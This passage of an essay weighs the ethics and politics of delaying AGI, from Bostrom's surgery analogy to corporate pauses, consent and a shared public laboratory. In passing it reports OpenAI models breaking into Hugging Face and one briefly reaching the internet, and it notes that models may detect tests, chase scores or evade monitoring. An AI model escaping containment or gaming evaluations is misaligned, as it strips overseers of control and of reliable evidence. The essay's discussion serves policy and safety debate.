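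He considers the reply that people who reach 70 or so have had a full life, so the interests of the young should count for more, which would favour waiting. He rejects it, arguing that old age seems like a natural end mainly because it now comes with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

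All of this assumes that everybody gets the treatment. If only a tenth of people received 1,400-year lives and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years, and Bostrom's simple rule would permit a risk of up to 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit. Some readers also worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient AI to dominate everyone else permanently. The models can't represent such outcomes because they count the worst outcome as zero remaining years.

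Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says Bostrom greatly influenced his views on AI, was shocked by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects more broadly that it leaves out future generations and measures what is good for existing people almost entirely by the length and quality of their own lives. Many people also want humanity to continue and would consider its extinction a terrible loss even if they personally had nothing to lose. His guess, which a survey could test, is that the average person would think it crazy to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

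Bostrom argues in his paper that concern for other people roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want AGI sooner for their grandparents' sake. When readers raised the wish for humanity to survive, he answered that it belonged in a separate analysis that takes the impersonal view. He said he studies the person-affecting view as one component of a more complicated ethics and doesn't endorse it all things considered. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

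This last point is true, but it doesn't justify leaving out the wish for humanity to survive. Someone can care less about future people than about themselves and still care whether there will be any. Extinction would harm existing people who have this wish by frustrating it, and a person-affecting calculation could include that harm without giving any weight to possible people.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to build superintelligence. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The deal is terrible by Bostrom's arithmetic too, since a 1% chance of losing 40 years shortens each passenger's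 life by almost five months on average. But the driver at least asks the passengers first. Häggström thinks that requiring everybody's consent to superintelligence would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring at least the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's stated restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. He insists that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first, and he dreads the paper reaching policymakers. Whether or not that is fair to Bostrom, readers could easily remember the surgery comparison but forget the restriction to existing people.

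### When the probabilities are guesses

The risk in all these models is a guess, because nobody has ever launched a superintelligence and there is no record of deaths like the one a surgeon has for an operation. The two median answers from AI researchers described earlier, 5% and 10%, fall on either side of the 9% limit for knowledge alone. Whether to build AGI would therefore depend on which answer is used, even though the difference between them may come largely from how the question was worded.

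Averaging the guesses and treating the result as the risk works if people have to decide immediately, but it ignores what they could learn by waiting. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and AGI would make life 10% better. The average risk is 10%, so launching now is worth 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99, compared with 1 for never launching. If a year of testing would reveal the true risk, people could wait and launch only if it turned out to be 1%, a plan worth about 1.04. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value."

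Information has option value only if it could change the decision. With 1,400-year lives, developers following Bostrom's simple rule would launch whether the risk was 1% or 19%, so a test that only revealed the risk would be useless. Testing becomes useful if developers can respond to a bad result by making the system safer. Bostrom models this by assuming that the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and that the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because some systems pass early.

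A rule for responding to evidence is therefore better than a fixed launch date. But the rule is only as reliable as the tests, and a dangerous model could pass a test if it detects that it is being tested.

A different response is precaution, which gives extra weight to dangers that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses the case for precaution when one option is well understood and the other could bring unknown surprises. If most surprises are bad, an analysis of only the known risks makes the second option look better than it is. In the illustration, launching now beats never launching by only 0.045. Someone who gave even a 5% weight to unforeseen ways that AGI could destroy everything would prefer not to launch. The same weight would hardly affect the choice if the benefit were 35 lifetimes, unless the surprises also threatened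 future generations.

In law, the precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious threat before scientists agree about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the existential threat from AI could in theory call for regulation on this basis, and criticizes opponents for treating the lack of scientific agreement as a reason to do nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the principle can forbid every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. Bostrom's heart patient is an example, since both surgery and waiting are risky.

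Irreversibility makes it clearer which choice is more cautious. If humanity waits ten years, it can still build AGI afterwards, but extinction would be permanent. In his review of earlier research, Jones cites a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when some of its costs are irreversible. Waiting has irreversible costs too, because people who die during the delay can't benefit from AGI. But the delay is reversible for humanity as a whole, which is another reason that the impersonal view favours patience more strongly.

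Waiting also preserves the choice best if people learn something useful in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that pausing to do safety research first isn't always the best plan. Research may be more productive on stronger models, and lessons from today's models may not apply to later ones. In one scenario, half the knowledge still applies after each unit of progress in capability, so only an eighth applies after three. But delaying the research until stronger models exist leaves people less protected from dangers that arise before then.

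A delay can also become permanent without anyone choosing to make it so. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, people could find another reason to postpone it, particularly if those in charge were always healthy enough to expect several more decades of life.

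## Whether AGI development can be slowed, and who should decide

Working out how long to delay AGI is useful only if somebody can delay it. Many people at AI companies doubt that anyone can. They argue that someone will build it whatever they do, so careful developers should build it first.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives Anthropic's version of this argument, which is that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to start a "race to the top" by showing that a cautious company can also make money, so that its rivals copy its precautions. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes an example from Amodei, who asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those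 companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

### What the argument assumes

For the argument to work, others have to be likely to succeed soon anyway, the careful developer has to be safer in fact, and its entry must not make everyone else faster or more reckless. A simple calculation shows how these assumptions interact. Suppose that without the careful company, somebody else would build AGI with probability *q*, and their AGI would cause a catastrophe with probability *b*. If the careful company enters, somebody certainly builds AGI. The company wins with probability *w* and then causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. Otherwise a rival wins, and the rival's risk is now *b*′ because the competition has changed how it behaves. Entering lowers the overall risk when

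*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*′ < *qb*.

Let *w* be 50%, *a* 10% and *b* 20%. If others were certain to build AGI, entering would help as long as *b*′ stayed below 30%. If the chance of others building it were only 50%, *b*′ would have to fall below 10%, so the company would have to halve its rivals' risk just by competing with them.

How likely others are to succeed depends partly on money, because a leading model costs billions of dollars to develop. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies had been able to spend that much, and three of them were getting little for it. OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace. If those two had never started, AGI might still be coming, but probably later. That matters because Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

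Companies seem to differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It is harder to say whether Anthropic is careful enough. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* compares a list from Amodei, which includes aggressive filtering of dangerous biology, a delayed model and support for export controls on chips, with one from his critic Nathan Calvin, which includes $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic's models did best on one of the cheating tests described earlier but worse than OpenAI's on the other, so those tests don't settle the matter either.

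Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. The usual defence is that a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* calls the result a vicious cycle, because looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. If so, a developer that starts out safer may no longer be safer when it reaches AGI.

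The assumption about speeding up the rest looks weakest. Zvi thinks Anthropic's example leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. In Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the commentator Liron Shapira similarly complains that a company known for worrying about safety makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still gathering the evidence for its finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace. Anthropic kept the causes of the speedup out of the published report, partly so that rivals couldn't use them as a guide. That was sensible, but it also suggests that the leader's discoveries would help the others go faster.

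On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's investor filing describes a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by late November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Some of them support faster AI progress, so not every signature indicates support for a slowdown.

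A company could accept most of these criticisms and still try to influence other companies from just behind the leader. Zvi notes that Amodei admits a race to the top doesn't require first place. But Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people give up too easily on not building dangerous AI. Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers described earlier, denies that a valuable technology is bound to be developed as fast as possible. Her counterexamples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms stopped some of their experiments until they agreed on rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. American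 regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Economic pressure can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections killed hundreds of thousands of people every year.

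These examples show that restraint is common, but few of them closely resemble AGI. A country that bans human cloning gives up little, and its neighbours gain no power over it by going ahead. Nuclear weapons are a closer match. Treaties have helped to keep the number of nuclear states small, but they came after the United States and the Soviet Union were in an arms race. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

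Grace thinks that slowing AGI development by even a few years might be very valuable, and that people are wrong to dismiss any slowdown that can't last forever. Agreeing to slow down may not require a treaty. Nobody has to enforce a ban on eating sand, because people know it would do them no good. If AGI were very likely to kill its makers, spreading convincing evidence of this might be enough to stop them from building it.

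One objection to a pause is that chips and new ideas would keep accumulating, so progress might jump dangerously when the pause ended. A rule that stops only the training of large models has this problem. Limits on chip production, which Grace also suggests, would avoid much of it.

### The United States and China

Grace uses a simple game to ask when rivals should race. Two players each decide whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. Someone who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If anybody builds, there is also a probability *d* of a disaster that costs both players 10. When the rival holds back, building is worth

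−1 − 10*d* + 10(1 − *d*) = 9 − 20*d*,

and holding back is worth 0, so a player should hold back if *d* is above 45%. When the rival builds, it is better to build too unless *d* is above 90%. In Grace's own example *d* is 50%, so each player wants to do whatever the other does, much as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

The same game is an ordinary arms race at the 5% or 10% risk that AI researchers typically gave. But the game's payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction were ten times worse than losing, players should hold back when the risk exceeds about 8%. Governments that agree about the danger could therefore still choose differently because one is more afraid of losing.

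In another of Grace's models, a developer races a rival that puts everything into speed, and half of the developer's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The model gives unaligned AI only a 7% chance of causing doom, yet the developer's best strategy is still to give up the race and work entirely on safety. Grace says the model probably isn't very good, but it does at least show that a careful developer could help by giving away its safety research instead of trying to win.

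The United States and China made a small start in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI's dangers (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

Amodei wants America and its allies to use that lead. He argues that they could slow down without falling behind if they kept advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stopped Chinese companies from copying their models. The plan might work for a while, but it could make an agreement harder, since China would have reason to see a proposed slowdown as a way of keeping it in second place. Grace argues that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China is in an excellent position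 to propose that both do so.

Both sides would need to detect cheating. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and suggested that tracking chips and electricity could make its job feasible. Such tracking has become harder as training has become more efficient. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips could train such a model in under four months, using a small fraction of the electricity of the largest data centres. The same chips can run trained models for customers, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were running as well as where they were.

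Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as an employee, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic has committed to this. Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to give each other's inspectors that access to their most secret laboratories. But a deal doesn't require catching every violation, as long as large ones are caught before they produce a decisive lead.

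### What companies and lawmakers have tried

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks that summer after its models broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and safety tests continued. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because one had briefly got onto the internet. It resumed on October 1 without live internet access, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

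Both pauses applied to work inside OpenAI, so scientists could keep using the released models throughout. OpenAI posted its 722 mathematical manuscripts five days after the second pause ended, so a short halt evidently needn't set science back much. The pauses also refute the strongest claim of inevitability, that a leading company can't stop. But they lasted only weeks, and each followed an embarrassing incident.

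On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also asked Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop a more powerful one. He calls this requirement a "control rod", Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*.

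The faster AI improves itself, the more this rule would slow it down. If each generation took a year to build the next, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter. If each took 30 days, the wait would make the cycle four times as long. The rule also fits the scientific case for AGI quite well, because biologists and mathematicians could use a model that had passed its safety tests during the wait, as long as nobody used it to build its successor.

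The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that a developer should pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, and that the limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Altman and Brockman want to keep building smarter AI, partly for science. Their proposal wouldn't restrict what anyone studied with a model below the limit, but it might delay a model capable of inventing new physics. They haven't said where the first limit would be.

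Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this measure. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives some of his figures. Lower prediction error is better, and the last column is a general measure of ability:

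| OpenAI model | Prediction error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, or rely even more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. He would combine tests of finished models with outside auditors, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a waiting period like Amodei's. His objection is convincing against using perplexity alone, but Altman and Brockman proposed using it alongside other evaluations, so the two companies may not disagree much.

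All of this is voluntary so far. On September 29, six companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence that Trump called "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. OpenAI says it often makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence permanently, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave scientists with AlphaFold and most of the general models they use now. The ban on precursors could take away many more of their tools. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If so, it would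 cover the kind of model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would do less damage to current research.

Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

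### Whether anyone may take the risk for everyone

Even if development can't be stopped, a company still needs to justify its own part in it. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled and described the remark as a threat in his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

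A positive expected value doesn't by itself give anyone permission to impose a risk on others. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who has refused, however good the odds. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires voluntary consent for experiments on people, including experiments that would yield valuable knowledge. Someone who expects to make a discovery is badly placed to decide how much risk others should accept for it.

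Nobody could live under a rule against imposing any risk on others. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, without the stranger's consent. Driving seems acceptable because the danger from each trip is tiny, nearly everyone benefits, and voters can change the laws that limit it. A 10% chance of extinction is not tiny, and AI companies still set most of the limits on AGI development.

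Physicists faced a version of this question before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, when some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The collider's operators went ahead without a vote, arguing that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm. Anyone could examine that argument, and it showed that the risk was close to zero. AGI's developers have no comparable argument, because AGI has no natural precedent.

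If AGI were delayed, people who died before it could cure them would have had no more say in the delay than others would have in a launch. Grace's strep vaccine example shows that excessive caution can kill. A government that bans a cure stops people from saving themselves, so it isn't enough to reply that a disease kills these patients, while a developer who launched a dangerous AGI would be doing the killing.

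People who would carry the risk of AGI should have a say in whether it is built. A dying patient may reasonably try a dangerous drug, but that doesn't entitle them to one that might also kill all their neighbours. The patient's need is a strong reason for the neighbours to agree, or to pay for other treatments, but the decision is still partly the neighbours'. Building AGI and slowing it down both impose something on people who object, so requiring unanimous consent would rule out both. People can reasonably demand a fair way of deciding instead.

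The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 2,000 people initially signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to The Daily Beast. The prohibition would not cover AGI unless it greatly exceeded human ability, so it would still allow a good deal of scientific research.

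Requiring public support as well as expert agreement is right, because scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for others. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, though, and researchers who disagree as much as Mitchell and Yudkowsky might never reach a consensus. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* discusses critics who object that only a global organization with essentially unchecked power could enforce such a ban. Zvi replies that there are other options, and that the critics' position amounts to building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible.

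In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% combines two groups who would disagree about what to do once somebody had proved it safe. The survey predates the Hugging Face incident. Americans also can't consent on behalf of everybody else. People might answer differently if asked to weigh a specific chance of extinction against a specific number of extra years of life.

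Company leaders say the public should decide. Altman and Brockman write that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use it. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that people who take Amodei's warnings seriously should stop entrusting him with so much power. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Amodei does ask for laws, so they disagree mainly about who should decide until those laws are passed.

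### A public project like CERN

Governments could also build AGI themselves. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Its members share the cost, and its founding agreement excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Its researchers discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

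Such a project would have advantages for science over a commercial race. Researchers could choose questions for their importance, while companies have an incentive to choose famous ones, as the Fields medallists complained. Researchers could also take time to explain each result before moving to the next. With no rival to beat, the project would have less reason to skip safety tests.

A shared laboratory might also be slow. Seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, agreed in 2006 to build the fusion reactor ITER. They hoped to start operating it around 2016, but in 2024 the project moved the start of its research to 2034. Money is another problem. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public, around fifty times CERN's annual budget. Investors paid that much because they expected products, and governments have never spent a similar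 amount on a shared laboratory.

The sequencing of the human genome suggests that competition and public science can work together. A public project was already under way in 1998 when the company Celera set out to finish first. The public project accelerated its work, and both announced drafts in 2000. The race probably sped up the sequencing, while the public project made its data free to everyone within a day of producing it. But the worst result of rushing would have been errors in the genome, so the scientists had much less reason to fear a race than AGI developers do.

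A shared AGI project would also have to stop others from building AGI, whereas CERN never had to stop anyone from building an accelerator. Otherwise the project would be just one more competitor. It would therefore need the inspections that are hard to arrange between the United States and China. If the project succeeded, it would also give a few officials the kind of power that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

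Governments could avoid both problems by sharing something less dangerous than AGI. One possibility is data like the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. A joint project to collect similar data on cells, drugs and materials would help any AI system that scientists later used, and it could start without an agreement about superintelligence.
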